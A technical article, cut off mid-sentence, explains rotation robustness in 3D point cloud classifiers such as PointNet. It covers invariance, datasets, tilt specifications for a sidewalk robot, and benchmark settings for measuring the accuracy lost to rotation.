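# Rotation robustness in 3D object classifiers: why it matters, how to build it in and how to certify it

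## What a 3D classifier receives, and what turning an object changes

A 3D object classifier assigns an object to a category, such as chair or airplane, from measurements of its shape. The measurements are often a point cloud, an unordered set of points on the object's surface, each with x, y and z coordinates. LiDAR scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly, and classifiers that work on them have uses in autonomous driving, robotics and augmented reality. Turning a chair changes the coordinates of its points but not its category, and a neural network that computes its answer from those coordinates may return a different class.

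Rotation robustness means that the predicted class stays correct over a stated range of rotations. Researchers pursue it by training on rotated objects, by bringing every object to a standard pose before classification, or by designing networks whose output cannot depend on the pose. In separate work on certification, researchers try to prove that no rotation within the range changes the predicted class for a given object.

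### How PointNet turns points into a class

Ordinary convolutional networks need input on a regular grid, so researchers long converted 3D data into voxels (small cubes) or rendered images before classifying it. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) introduced a network that takes raw point coordinates instead. Much of the later work on rotation uses or modifies this network.

For each object, Qi and colleagues sample 1,024 points from the surface and scale them to fit inside a sphere of radius 1. The input is then a table with one row per point and three columns. A small neural network $h$, a multi-layer perceptron (alternating weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions), takes the three coordinates of one point and returns 1,024 numbers, called features. Every point goes through the same $h$ with the same weights. Next comes max pooling: for each of the 1,024 features, PointNet keeps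 only the largest value that any point produced. This leaves a single list of 1,024 numbers for the whole object. A final perceptron $\gamma$, with layers of 512 and 256 units, converts the list into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. For a cloud $P$ with points $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

$$f(P) = \gamma\big(\max_i h(p_i)\big),$$

where the maximum runs over the points, separately for each feature.

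Taking the maximum makes the order of the rows irrelevant. A table of $n$ points has $n!$ possible orderings, all of which describe the same object, and the largest of 3, 7 and 5 is 7 in any order. On ModelNet40, a standard collection of computer-aided design (CAD) models, Qi and colleagues got 24.2% accuracy from a perceptron given the unsorted table, 45.0% after sorting the points first, and 87.1% with max pooling.

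PointNet has no comparable protection against rotation, because $h$ works directly on the x, y and z values. Qi and colleagues plotted where in space some of the learned features take high values, and found that each feature responded to points in its own region. The pooled list therefore records roughly which regions of space contain part of the object. Turning a chair by 90° moves its backrest into a different region, so $\gamma$ receives a different list, possibly one unlike any in the training data.

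PointNet can tolerate many missing points. Each pooled feature comes from a single point, so at most 1,024 points determine the whole list, and most of the others can be removed without effect. Deleting half of the points lowered PointNet's accuracy by only 2.4% or 3.8%, depending on how Qi and colleagues chose which ones to keep. The remaining points kept their positions, whereas a rotation moves nearly every point.

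### What a rotation does to the coordinates

Let the z-axis be the upright axis, the vertical direction set by gravity. A rotation about it, called yaw, leaves the object standing and changes the way it faces. Yaw by an angle $\theta$ multiplies each point by a $3 \times 3$ matrix $R_z(\theta)$, which mixes the two horizontal coordinates and keeps the height, so that $(x, y, z)$ becomes $(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta,\; z)$. This is also the form in which Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, feed yaw into their certification method.

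Suppose the wing tip of a model airplane lies at $(1, 0, 0)$. A yaw of 60° takes it to $(0.5, 0.866, 0)$, and a yaw of 5° to $(0.996, 0.087, 0)$. For a general point at distance $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$ from the axis, the squared distance between the old and new positions is

$$r^2\big[(\cos\theta - 1)^2 + \sin^2\theta\big] = 2r^2(1 - \cos\theta) = 4r^2\sin^2(\theta/2),$$

and the point therefore moves by $2r\sin(\theta/2)$. At $r = 1$ that is 0.087 for 5° and exactly 1.0 for 60°, which is the radius of the sphere that holds the object. Points on the axis do not move at all. For scale, Qi and colleagues added random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the points during training. A 5° turn, which a person might not notice, shifts the wing tip by more than four times as much.

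Jitter and rotation differ in another way. Jitter moves each point independently and slightly deforms the object, while a rotation moves all points together. A rotation matrix satisfies $R^\top R = I$, where $R^\top$ is the transpose and $I$ the identity matrix, so for any two points $p$ and $q$

$$\|Rp - Rq\|^2 = (p-q)^\top R^\top R\,(p-q) = \|p - q\|^2.$$

Turning an object preserves every distance and angle within it. An airplane's wingspan, its fuselage length and the gap between its engines are the same in the turned point cloud. Only the object's orientation relative to the coordinate axes changes, and that does not affect its class.

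Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, measured how much this change affects a network's embeddings, the lists of features from which the last layer computes the class scores. They compared the embeddings of turned objects by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction. On ModelNet40, as the yaw went from 80° to 120°, the average similarity fell by 0.259 for PointNet, the largest drop among the standard designs they tested. For RIConv, which replaces raw coordinates with quantities that rotation cannot alter, the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They left out bottles, vases and cones, which would make a network look more robust than it is. When a vase turns about its own axis, each point lands roughly where another one was, so the set of points hardly changes.

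### Yaw, tilt and the full set of rotations

The set of all rotations in three dimensions is called SO(3). It consists of the $3 \times 3$ matrices $R$ with $R^\top R = I$ and determinant 1. The determinant condition rules out mirror images, which also preserve distances but would turn a left shoe into a right one.

Three numbers are enough to specify any rotation in SO(3). Park and Park (2026), in *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization*, use a vector whose direction gives the axis of rotation and whose length gives the angle. Restricting the vector to the upright axis leaves one free number and produces a yaw. Restricting it to the horizontal plane leaves two, the direction in which the object leans and how far, and produces a tilt. An unrestricted vector covers all of SO(3). Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *On Isometry Robustness of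 Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, build any rotation in SO(3) from three successive turns about the x, y and z axes.

The displacement formula holds for any axis, with $r$ as the distance from that axis. Tilt therefore moves points that yaw leaves in place, such as the top of a lamp that stands on the upright axis. Tilt also changes the heights of points, which yaw never does.

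### Invariance, equivariance and robustness

Write $RP$ for the cloud that results from rotating every point of $P$ by $R$. A network $f$ is invariant to a set $S$ of rotations if

$$f(RP) = f(P) \quad \text{for every cloud } P \text{ and every } R \in S.$$

*A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) states the condition in this form for transformations in general. The condition requires the scores to match exactly, which is stricter than requiring the same winning class.

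Equivariance is the wider notion. A function $\varphi$ is equivariant if

$$\varphi(RP) = \rho(R)\,\varphi(P),$$

where $\rho(R)$ is a known matrix that depends only on the rotation. The average position of the points is a simple example: rotate the cloud and the average rotates with it, so here $\rho(R) = R$. As Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, point out, invariance is the special case in which $\rho(R)$ is always the identity. Some networks keep their internal features equivariant from layer to layer and extract an invariant answer only at the end.

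Robustness over a range concerns one object at a time. Let $P$ have the true class $y$, let $f_c$ be the score for class $c$, and let $\theta$ stand for the angle or angles of the rotation, with lower limit $l$ and upper limit $u$. The network is robust for $P$ over this range if

$$\arg\max_c f_c(R_\theta P) = y \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [l, u].$$

Robustness allows the scores to change with the angle, as long as the correct class keeps the highest score. Robustness and invariance don't imply each other. A network that answered "chair" to every input would be perfectly invariant but nearly useless. A network can also classify a particular airplane correctly at every angle from −60° to 60° without being invariant to rotation.

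Exact invariance to small rotations also tends to extend to larger ones. If no yaw of up to 5° changed a network's output, whatever the input, then no larger yaw would either, because it can be made from repeated small ones. Small tilts in different directions can combine to produce any rotation, including yaw, so a network invariant to every small tilt is invariant to all of SO(3). A requirement that stops at some angle, such as tilts of at most 10°, is therefore best stated as robustness.

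### Why the T-Net does not make PointNet invariant

Because rotation should not affect an object's class, Qi and colleagues gave PointNet a component to handle it, called the T-Net. The T-Net is a second, smaller PointNet that takes the same point cloud and outputs a $3 \times 3$ matrix $A(P)$. The main network first multiplies every point by this matrix, which is meant to bring each object to a canonical pose, a standard orientation, whatever its original one. Another T-Net does the same for intermediate features with a $64 \times 64$ matrix. The T-Nets do not make PointNet invariant to rotation and translation, although that is their purpose and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents them as achieving it.

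Suppose a rotation $Q$ turns the object. A point $p$ arrives as $Qp$, the T-Net outputs $A(QP)$, and the main network receives $A(QP)\,Qp$ where it previously received $A(P)\,p$. The two agree for every point if

$$A(QP) = A(P)\,Q^\top.$$

The frame that the T-Net predicts has to turn with the object. Lippmann and Hamprecht derive invariance from this condition for alignment methods in general. Nothing in the T-Net enforces it, since the T-Net works on raw coordinates and is as sensitive to orientation as the rest of the network. At the start of training it outputs the identity matrix for every input, which violates the condition for every nonzero rotation. Training then adjusts the T-Net only as far as this helps to classify the training objects in their training poses. Its $3 \times 3$ output need not be a rotation and can stretch or shear the object. Qi and colleagues added a penalty that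 pushes the $64 \times 64$ matrix towards preserving lengths, but they did not apply it to the $3 \times 3$ matrix.

The T-Nets improve accuracy on the ordinary ModelNet40 test from 87.1% to 87.9% with the first alone and to 89.2% with both. These gains do not measure invariance, because the test objects all stand upright. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that PointNet's accuracy dropped to around 40% when objects were turned by 90° or 180° about the y-axis. *Rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2019), by a different group, Zhao, Yang and colleagues, also reports that PointNet is vulnerable to rotation with its T-Nets in place. The size of the drop will depend on which rotations the training included, but the T-Nets do not guarantee invariance whichever rotations are used. Gandikota and colleagues make the same objection to learned alignment modules in general.

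### The datasets and their upright objects

Most experiments on rotation use one or more of four datasets. ModelNet40 contains 12,311 CAD models of man-made objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. ShapeNetPart contains 16,881 shapes in 16 categories from the larger ShapeNet collection. It is usually used for part segmentation, in which the network labels each point with the part it belongs to, such as a chair leg or a cup handle. The objects in both datasets are synthetic and already aligned upright.

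The other two datasets come from scanners. ScanObjectNN consists of objects from real indoor scans. S3DIS covers 271 rooms in six building areas and labels each point with one of 13 categories, such as table, floor or wall. Furniture in real rooms can face any direction, but most of it is upright.

Chowdhury and colleagues observe that almost all progress on point cloud networks rests on clean, aligned CAD models. The usual training method only partly compensates for this alignment. Qi and colleagues rotated each training object by a random angle about the upright axis, so PointNet's training data included every yaw but no tilt. Height is then the only coordinate that keeps its meaning from object to object, and a network can come to depend on it (a flat surface at a certain height suggests a table) without losing accuracy on the standard test. Park and Park found the consequence on S3DIS,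 where the performance of a model trained with random yaws collapsed when they tilted the rooms.

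## Deciding which rotations a model must withstand

### The case for any yaw and small tilts

The collapse on tilted rooms matters only if a model in use will ever receive one. According to Lorenz and colleagues, an object's rotation about the upright axis is often arbitrary, so any model should cope with every heading. They add that small rotations about the other axes shouldn't fool it either.

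The argument seems to need three unstated premises: gravity fixes which way is up, so large tilts are rare; nothing comparable fixes which way is front; and an object's class does not depend on its pose.

The requirement has a compact mathematical form. Every rotation $R$ in SO(3) is a yaw followed by a tilt,

$$R = T_u(\alpha)\,R_z(\theta),$$

where $T_u(\alpha)$ leans the object by an angle $\alpha$ between 0° and 180° about some horizontal axis $u$. The yaw leaves the upright axis in place, so $\alpha$ is the angle between that axis before and after the rotation, and $\cos\alpha$ is the bottom-right entry of $R$. "Any yaw and small tilts" leaves $\theta$ free and caps $\alpha$ at some $\alpha_{\max}$. If one picks rotations uniformly from SO(3), a fraction $(1-\cos\alpha_{\max})/2$ of them falls under the cap: 0.2% for 5°, 1.7% for 15° and half for 90°. A model that copes with every heading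 and a 15° lean therefore faces a tiny part of what full rotation robustness would demand.

Lorenz and colleagues do not define how small a "small" rotation is. They tested yaw up to ±60°, but no more than ±5° when all three axes varied, because the computation their proofs require grows exponentially with the number of axes. Those limits reflect the method, so the range that a particular model must withstand has to be chosen based on how that model will be used.

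### Up, front and the class in hard cases

The premise about gravity combines two claims, that the object stands on its own base and that the z-axis of the data is vertical, and either can be false while the other is true. Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026) assigned orientations to 114,000 everyday objects filmed by non-experts in *Every9D-22M*, and they note that the vertical axis of a scene need not match an object's own top. For instance, a book usually lies with its front cover facing the ceiling.

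Some objects have no clear top. Sommer and colleagues checked 125 of their training labels by hand and found nine that were off by more than 30°. Only two were mistakes. Five were half-turn ambiguities that can't be resolved from appearance, as with a switched-off smartphone, and two involved objects with no well-defined orientation, such as a round hairbrush. A 10° tilt is undefined for such a hairbrush because it has no upright position to measure from.

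Many objects do have a front. Sommer and colleagues define a chair's front as the side opposite the backrest, but they give a bottle only an upward direction. A classifier is affected by where the front points in the sensor's coordinates, and in traffic some directions are far more common than others, since most cars on a highway face along the lane. Yaw robustness is still worth having there, because it is especially important that a driving system recognize the rare car that has spun across the lane.

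Standard practice in 3D detection, which locates objects as well as classifying them, already assumes both premises. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) describes the box around an object with seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading. This format cannot represent a box that leans.

Rotating an object's recorded coordinates also doesn't always match what a sensor would record if the object itself turned. A LiDAR scanner records only the surfaces that face it. If a car turns in place so that its side faces the scanner instead of its rear, rotating the old points can't produce the new ones. Rotating the coordinates is exact for a complete CAD model and nearly exact when the sensor itself tilts, but it is only an approximation for a real object that turns in front of a scanner. A classifier that passes a test on rotated coordinates may therefore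 still fail at some real headings.

Whoever defines the classes decides whether they depend on pose. An object can be a "chair" in any pose, but "fallen person" depends on pose, and "oncoming car" depends even on yaw.

### Where tilt comes from

A slope changes a classifier's input only if it tilts the object relative to the sensor's axes. When a robot and a litter bin stand on the same ramp, both lean equally, so the bin still appears upright in the robot's data. A person on that ramp stands vertically and therefore appears to lean. Software can level the data with an inertial sensor, which measures the direction of gravity, but then the person appears upright and the bin appears to lean.

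Engineers usually give slopes as a ratio or percentage. The angle is the arctangent of that ratio, so a 10% grade is 5.7°. The U.S. Access Board's *Public Right-of-Way Accessibility Guidelines* set slope limits for sidewalks and curb ramps. For roads, a University of Kentucky table lists maximum grades by terrain and speed. The Texas Department of Transportation's *4.8.1 Grades* allows up to 15% in very constrained conditions.

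| Surface | Steepest slope | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk, across the direction of travel | 1:48 | 1.2° |
| Sidewalk, along the direction of travel | 1:20 | 2.9° |
| Curb ramp | 1:12 | 4.8° |
| Flared side of a curb ramp | 1:10 | 5.7° |
| Texas road, very constrained conditions | 15% | 8.5° |
| Kentucky rural local road, mountainous terrain, 15 mph | 17% | 9.6° |

These are design limits with exceptions. For example, a sidewalk may be as steep as the street beside it, and older surfaces may not comply. Uneven floors add a little more tilt. The Access Board permits a bevelled step of up to half an inch (13 mm), which tilts an object with a 30 cm wide base by 2.5° when it is under one edge of the base.

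Another source of rotation is error in the sensor's calibration, which tells the software at what angle the sensor is mounted on the vehicle. Any error in that angle rotates every point cloud. Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026), in *FlowCalib*, built a method for detecting such errors and trained it on real driving scans rotated by 0.5° to 5°. They chose that range themselves, so it doesn't show how large the errors are on the road. They also tested four 3D detectors that use both LiDAR and cameras. Misaligning the LiDAR reduced performance much more than misaligning the cameras, even though the error between the two sensors was the same.

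A yaw error of 3° shifts the apparent position of an object 100 metres ahead sideways by 5.2 metres, more than the width of a lane. This is mainly a problem for locating the object, because a classifier that receives it already cut out and centred only has to handle a 3° turn.

Careful calibration can do better than that. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) gives intervals for the angles between a LiDAR and a camera. With a 16-channel LiDAR, the average interval was up to 0.88° wide for pitch (leaning forward or back), compared with 0.20° for roll (leaning sideways) and 0.27° for yaw. The paper attributes the difference to the scanner's coarse vertical resolution. Pitch is a form of tilt, so training a model only on yaw leaves out the angle that calibration estimates least precisely.

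Even errors of this size can matter. Zhao and colleagues also name inaccurate calibration as a source of small rotations, and they fooled classifiers more than 95% of the time with angles limited to ±2.81°. Their attack searched for the worst case and also stretched the objects slightly, so a random calibration error would do less harm.

According to *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection*, LiDARs on road vehicles roll and pitch by less than 5°, while those on drones and four-legged robots do so by up to 20°. Most detection benchmarks are designed for the steadier road vehicles. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) set a competition task in which detectors trained on labelled vehicle data had to work on unlabelled data from drones and four-legged robots.

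None of these sources tilts an object much beyond 20°, but an object that has fallen over can tilt much further. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their attack with a rotated traffic cone that PointNet misclassifies, and they point out that such cones are common on real roads. A cone on its side has tilted by roughly 90°, which is far too much to count as a small rotation.

### Uses that need every rotation

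A classifier needs to be robust over all of SO(3) when objects can appear in any orientation. Loose machine parts in a bin prop each other up at all angles, so a robot picking them out can't assume that any of them will be upright. Objects that tumble through the air or in orbit pass through many orientations in a few seconds.

A classifier for scans from hand-held video may need to withstand every rotation, even when the object stands upright on a table. Sommer and colleagues note that structure-from-motion software, which reconstructs a 3D shape from overlapping images, returns points in an arbitrary coordinate frame. The videos they used had a known vertical axis only because the collection's creators had aligned each scene with gravity. If this alignment can be done reliably, the model only has to withstand the tilts of the objects themselves.

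Toppled objects are an intermediate case. A cone or a bin comes to rest in only a few ways and rarely balances at 45°. A short list of resting poses, each at any yaw and with a small tilt allowed, covers these objects without requiring the model to withstand every rotation.

A sensor in an unusual but fixed position needs no extra robustness to rotation. In *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026), the scanner is on an indoor crane, 2.94 metres above the ground. Because its angle is constant, one fixed matrix can make the points upright. The matrix can't restore the parts of a body that the scanner misses from above, and the researchers recorded new data from the crane to adapt existing detectors.

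### When orientation carries the answer

A fully rotation-invariant classifier cannot distinguish classes that differ only in pose. Let $P$ be the point cloud of a standing person and $R$ a rotation that lays it on the floor. The classifier gives $P$ and $RP$ the same scores, so if the correct labels are "standing" and "fallen", it must get one of them wrong, however it was trained. Real people bend when they fall, so an invariant classifier could still detect some falls from the shape of the body.

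Radar fall detection shows what a rotation-invariant model loses. *mmFall* (2020) treats the points on a person as a statistical distribution and relates its covariance matrix $C$, which describes how far the points spread in each direction, to the person's pose. A rotation $R$ changes $C$ to $RCR^\top$. The amount of spread along each main direction stays the same, but the directions turn with the body. An invariant model can therefore still detect that the body is long and narrow, but not whether its long direction is vertical.

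Height matters as well. *Advanced Millimeter-Wave Radar System for Real-Time Multiple-Human Tracking and Fall Detection* (2024) separates walking, sitting and fallen people, and uses points concentrated near the ground to detect falls with 99.0% sensitivity. The system had trouble with people who deliberately lay down on a mattress, though a raised bed was easier because the z-coordinates differ. Centring each object, a usual step before PointNet, removes its height above the floor, so a designer can lose this information even without choosing an invariant network.

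Robots that search for people on the ground rely on the floor in the same way. In *Fast and Robust Detection of Fallen People from a Mobile Robot* (2017), the camera is 1.16 metres above the floor and parallel to it, and the method first discards everything above a maximum height. In *Casualty Detection from 3D Point Cloud Data*, Saputra and Kormushev (2018) find the ground plane, project the points onto it and look for the outline of a body. Their method found a dummy in every position, orientation and camera angle they tried. It tolerates changes of heading and camera tilt because it measures both against the floor, a reference that a fully invariant model would not use.

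Vehicles raise the same issue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 218* records that on June 1, 2020, a Tesla Model 3 on a highway in Taiwan drove into a truck that lay overturned across the road. The driver told emergency responders that the car was in Autopilot mode, according to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020). Neither account establishes why the car failed to stop or indicates that a point cloud classifier was involved. Still, a perception system in this situation should recognise a truck at a 90° tilt. It should also register the tilt, because a truck on its side will not drive away.

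The two demands conflict only if a single label has to meet both. *nuScenes* (2019), a large driving dataset, records the pose of pedestrians and the state of vehicles as attributes, separate from the class. The *data card nuScenes* counts 13,939 pedestrian labels as sitting or lying down, 46,530 as standing and 157,444 as moving, all under the same pedestrian class. A network can likewise have a class output that withstands rotation and a state output that responds to it. Data on people sitting or lying down are limited, though, because they make up only 6% of these labels and the dataset does not separate the two poses.

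A model that is invariant only to yaw keeps all of this information, because yaw changes neither a point's height nor how far a body leans. This is a good reason to require robustness only to yaw and small tilts when the application allows it.

### Sideways photos and silent failure

Software can also introduce unplanned rotations. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, studied this in multi-view 3D models, which take a set of photos and estimate the 3D scene and each camera's position and direction. Their numbers do not carry over to point cloud classifiers, but the study still shows how such a failure can arise and go unnoticed.

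Many cameras store a portrait shot sideways, with a tag in the file that records how to rotate it for display. In October 2026, Shi and Gong checked the official software of five models and found that four ignored the tag, so a photo that looked upright to the user could reach the model sideways.

Shi and Gong gave each model sets of twelve photos, with three turned sideways. The score, AUC@30, runs from 0 to 1 and summarises how many pairs of estimated cameras have the right relative rotation and direction, for error limits from 0° to 30°. Before scoring, they corrected for the known turn of each photo, so models were not penalised for reporting a turned camera. They also tested photos that ETH3D, a standard benchmark, already stores sideways.

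| Model | Score, all upright | Loss, 3 of 12 sideways | Loss, ETH3D's own sideways photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The first two columns of scores cover 30 scenes, and the last covers four others. With MapAnything, sideways photos also lowered the scores for pairs of upright photos. On ETH3D's own sets, these pairs scored 0.44 with the sideways photos present and 0.58 after Shi and Gong turned those photos upright.

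The models' confidence did not reliably drop on rotated photos. For the two models that rotation hurt most, Depth Anything 3 and MapAnything, a rotated photo got lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in only 70% and 62% of comparisons, respectively, where chance would give 50%. Benchmark scores did not reveal the problem either, because the evaluation code for Depth Anything 3 skips 33 of ETH3D's 34 sideways photos, and the code for MapAnything uses a list of file names to turn them upright.

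Two programs that detect a photo's orientation corrected at least 95% of the rotated photos but also turned 3% to 5% of the upright ones, which lowered every model's score by 0.03 to 0.06 on sets that needed no correction. A program that estimates the direction of gravity turned none of the upright photos and corrected 97% of the sideways ones, but only 15% of the upside-down ones. Anyone who adds an orientation step to a point cloud system should likewise test it on objects that are already correctly oriented.

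### A specification for a sidewalk robot

A delivery robot that travels on American sidewalks might use LiDAR data to classify nearby objects as a person, bicycle, litter bin or traffic cone. Its classifier would receive one object at a time, in coordinates whose z-axis is perpendicular to the robot's base.

Yaw is simple. The robot can approach from any side, so the range is the full circle.

The tilt limit can be set by adding up the sources of tilt. The worst ordinary surface is the foot of a curb ramp, where the robot stands in a gutter that slopes down towards the ramp and the object stands on the ramp. The Access Board limits the change of grade there to 13.3%, unless the builder adds a nearly flat strip between the two. A gutter at 1:20 and a ramp at 1:12 reach that limit, and their angles add up to 7.6°. A cross slope adds 1.2°, a half-inch step under the object adds 2.5°, and calibration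 error is allowed 1°, assuming someone checks the calibration regularly. The combined rotation can't exceed the sum of these angles, so the total is at most 12.3°. A limit of 15° leaves a little room for the robot to rock when it brakes. It also covers a person standing upright on a 17% street while the robot leans with the road, where the street's slope (9.6°), the cross slope (1.2°) and calibration error (1°) add up to 11.8°.

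For an object $P$ of class $y$, the requirement on the class is then

$$\arg\max_c f_c(RP) = y \quad \text{for every } R \in \mathrm{SO}(3) \text{ with } R_{33} \ge \cos 15° \approx 0.966,$$

where $R_{33}$ is the bottom-right entry of $R$. The full specification adds the fallen objects and the information that the system has to keep.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Yaw | Correct class at every angle from −180° to 180° |
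| Tilt | Correct class for every lean up to 15°, in any direction and at every yaw |
| Toppled cones, bins and bicycles | Correct class in each pose in which the object can rest, at every yaw and with up to 15° of further tilt |
| People | Class "person" in any posture, with a separate output for standing, sitting or lying |
| Height above the ground | Passed to the state output as its own number, because centring removes it |
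| Sensor orientation | An alarm that compares the measured ground plane with the expected one and does not use the classifier's confidence |

The numbers would change with the platform; a four-legged robot that sways by 20°, for example, needs a larger tilt limit or software that levels each scan first. The requirement for people also suggests a quick acceptance test, which is to rotate the scan of a standing person by 90° onto the floor and run the system again. The class should remain "person" and the state should change from standing to lying. A system whose inputs and network are fully invariant to rotation will always miss the change of state.

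## Measuring how much accuracy rotation costs

### Train once, test twice

The sidewalk robot's specification lists the poses in which its classifier must give the correct class. To measure how far a model is from meeting such a specification, testers train it once, then test it on the original test objects and on rotated copies of them. The difference between the two accuracies is the accuracy lost to rotation.

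Wang, Tian and Coskunuzer (2026) follow this procedure in *Heat Field Signatures*. They give each test object its own random rotation and use the same model in both tests. They also use the same points, so resampling the object's surface can't account for the difference in accuracy. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, and treat differences of up to about two points as noise. Four standard networks, all trained with random yaw, lost between 11 and 48 points on scanned trees, reconstructed neurons and structures inside cells.

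### The settings z/z, SO(3)/SO(3) and z/SO(3)

The size of the drop depends on the rotations used in training. *Learning SO(3) Equivariant Representations with Spherical CNNs* (Esteves, Allen-Blanchette et al., 2017) therefore defined three settings, which are now the convention in work on rotation. Each setting's name gives the training rotations first and the test rotations second, with z for yaw and SO(3) for any rotation. The paper's accuracies on ModelNet40, in percent, include the following:

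| Network | Input | z/z | SO(3)/SO(3) | z/SO(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Points | 89.2 | 83.6 | 14.7 |
| PointNet++ | Points | 89.3 | 85.0 | 28.6 |
| SubVolSup | Voxels | 88.5 | 82.7 | 36.6 |
| RotationNet | 20 images | 92.4 | 80.0 | 20.2 |
| MVCNN | 12 images | 89.5 | 77.6 | 70.1 |
| Spherical CNN | Distances along rays | 88.9 | 86.9 | 78.6 |

PointNet++ extends PointNet by grouping neighbouring points, and Esteves and colleagues designed the spherical CNN to be equivariant.

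The z/z setting measures accuracy on upright objects that face any direction, so it doesn't show how well a classifier handles tilted objects. RotationNet, for example, had the best z/z score in the table but the second-worst z/SO(3) score.

SO(3)/SO(3) measures how well a network classifies objects in any orientation after training on objects in varied orientations. PointNet's accuracy was 5.6 points lower than under z/z and RotationNet's was 12.4 points lower, so the extra variety in training reduced accuracy.

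In the z/SO(3) setting, most test orientations are new to the network. PointNet's 14.7% is not far above the 2.5% expected from random guessing among 40 classes. This setting also exposes flaws in networks that are meant to be invariant. An exactly invariant network would score about the same in all three columns, but the spherical CNN lost 8.3 points between the second and the third. Esteves and colleagues attribute this to its sampling grid, whose cells shrink towards the poles. Yaw keeps each part of the object at the same latitude, and so in cells of the same size, but tilt moves parts to latitudes where the cells are larger or smaller.

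Newer networks have the same problem. On randomly rotated ModelNet40 objects, Park and Park measured an accuracy of 12.5% for PointNet++ and 16.0% for the newer PointNeXt-S. When they used the correct labels to search for the best pose for each object, accuracy rose to 86.1% and 92.0%.

For a model that only needs to withstand any yaw and small tilts, say up to 15°, z/SO(3) is the wrong test. Only 1.7% of uniformly drawn rotations tilt the object by 15° or less. That is about 42 of ModelNet40's 2,468 test objects, too few for the model's accuracy on them to affect the score much. A better test draws the yaw and the tilt direction uniformly from the full circle, and the cosine of the tilt angle $\alpha$ uniformly between $\cos 15°$ and 1. Every rotation within the specification is then equally likely.

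A test that only repeats the training rotations is also uninformative. In Park and Park's experiments, the model that lost 42 points of accuracy on tilted rooms lost only 1 under yaw, which its training had covered.

### The 15° limit in ModelNet40-C

The ModelNet40-C benchmark tests a much narrower range of rotations, at most 15° about the x, y and z axes. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the benchmark, which applies 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, missing points and rotation, to the ModelNet40 test objects at five levels of severity.

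If all three angles reach 15° at once, the total rotation is up to 27° and the object leans by about 21°. Rotations within these limits make up 0.2% of SO(3). A uniformly drawn rotation turns an object by 126° on average, so the ModelNet40-C test looks mild compared with z/SO(3).

Even so, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 36.8% for PointNet and from 7.1% to 18.1% for PCT, a transformer-based network that did best of the six tested. These figures are averages over the five severity levels. At the highest level, the best mitigation that Sun and colleagues found still left an error rate of 35.6%. They had trained the networks without any rotation, though, so part of the increase may come from small yaws that the usual training would have covered.

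Sun and colleagues kept the rotations small because larger ones might also confuse people, who have no colour to help them in a point cloud. This is a reasonable concern for a comparison with human vision, but it matters little for a robot that will encounter objects in those poses anyway. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022) introduced a similar benchmark, ModelNet-C, which also uses only small rotations, on the grounds that in practice people mostly observe objects from common viewpoints with small variations.

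It is fair to assume that tilts are small, but yaw can take any value because a robot may approach a bicycle from any side. A model trained only on bicycles at one heading could pass either benchmark's rotation test and still fail on a bicycle turned by 90°. Both tests are useful for small tilts, but larger yaw angles need a separate test.

### Sweeping the angle about each axis

An angle sweep shows at which angles a model fails, which a single score for random rotations does not. Researchers turn every test object by the same angle, record the accuracy, and repeat for the next angle. Chowdhury and colleagues swept the full circle in steps of 10° about each of the three coordinate axes and about one random axis per object, which gave 144 accuracies per model (36 angles on each of four axes).

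Yaw and tilt need separate curves because they can affect accuracy quite differently. A model trained with random yaw should have a nearly flat yaw curve, while its tilt curves may fall steeply. If the tilt limit is 15°, a sweep in 10° steps would test only 0° and 10° within the range, so the tilt sweep needs steps of one or two degrees.

Testing more objects makes it possible to detect smaller dips in the curve. Chowdhury and colleagues used 300 objects in their sweep, so each accuracy had a standard error of 1.5 to 2.4 points, and a 3-point dip at one angle could be due to chance. With all 2,468 ModelNet40 test objects, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 0.6 points.

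Testers should check which axis is vertical before they start. In a dataset whose vertical axis is y, a sweep about z measures accuracy under tilt, and anyone who mistakes it for yaw will draw the wrong conclusion.

Turning the object by the same angle about all three axes in succession looks like a convenient way to combine them, but the results are misleading. The total angle $\varphi$ of a rotation matrix $R$ follows from the sum of its diagonal entries, $\operatorname{tr} R$:

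$$\cos\varphi = \frac{\operatorname{tr} R - 1}{2}.$$

For three successive turns by the same angle $a$, the diagonal sums to $3\cos^2 a + \sin^3 a$, or to $3\cos^2 a - \sin^3 a$ if the order of the turns is reversed. Each expression has the same value at 120° as at 60°, so the supposedly harsher 120° test turns the object no further than the 60° test. At 180° both expressions equal 3, so $\varphi = 0$ and the object is back where it started. Chowdhury and colleagues excluded such rotations from their statistics because larger nominal angles did not mean larger rotations.

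### Comparing the features of an object and its rotated copy

Accuracy cannot show whether a model is invariant, because a model can also keep its accuracy for reasons that lie in the data. Wang and colleagues therefore also compare features directly. If $\Phi(P)$ is the list of features for a point cloud $P$, and $R$ is a random rotation, they compute

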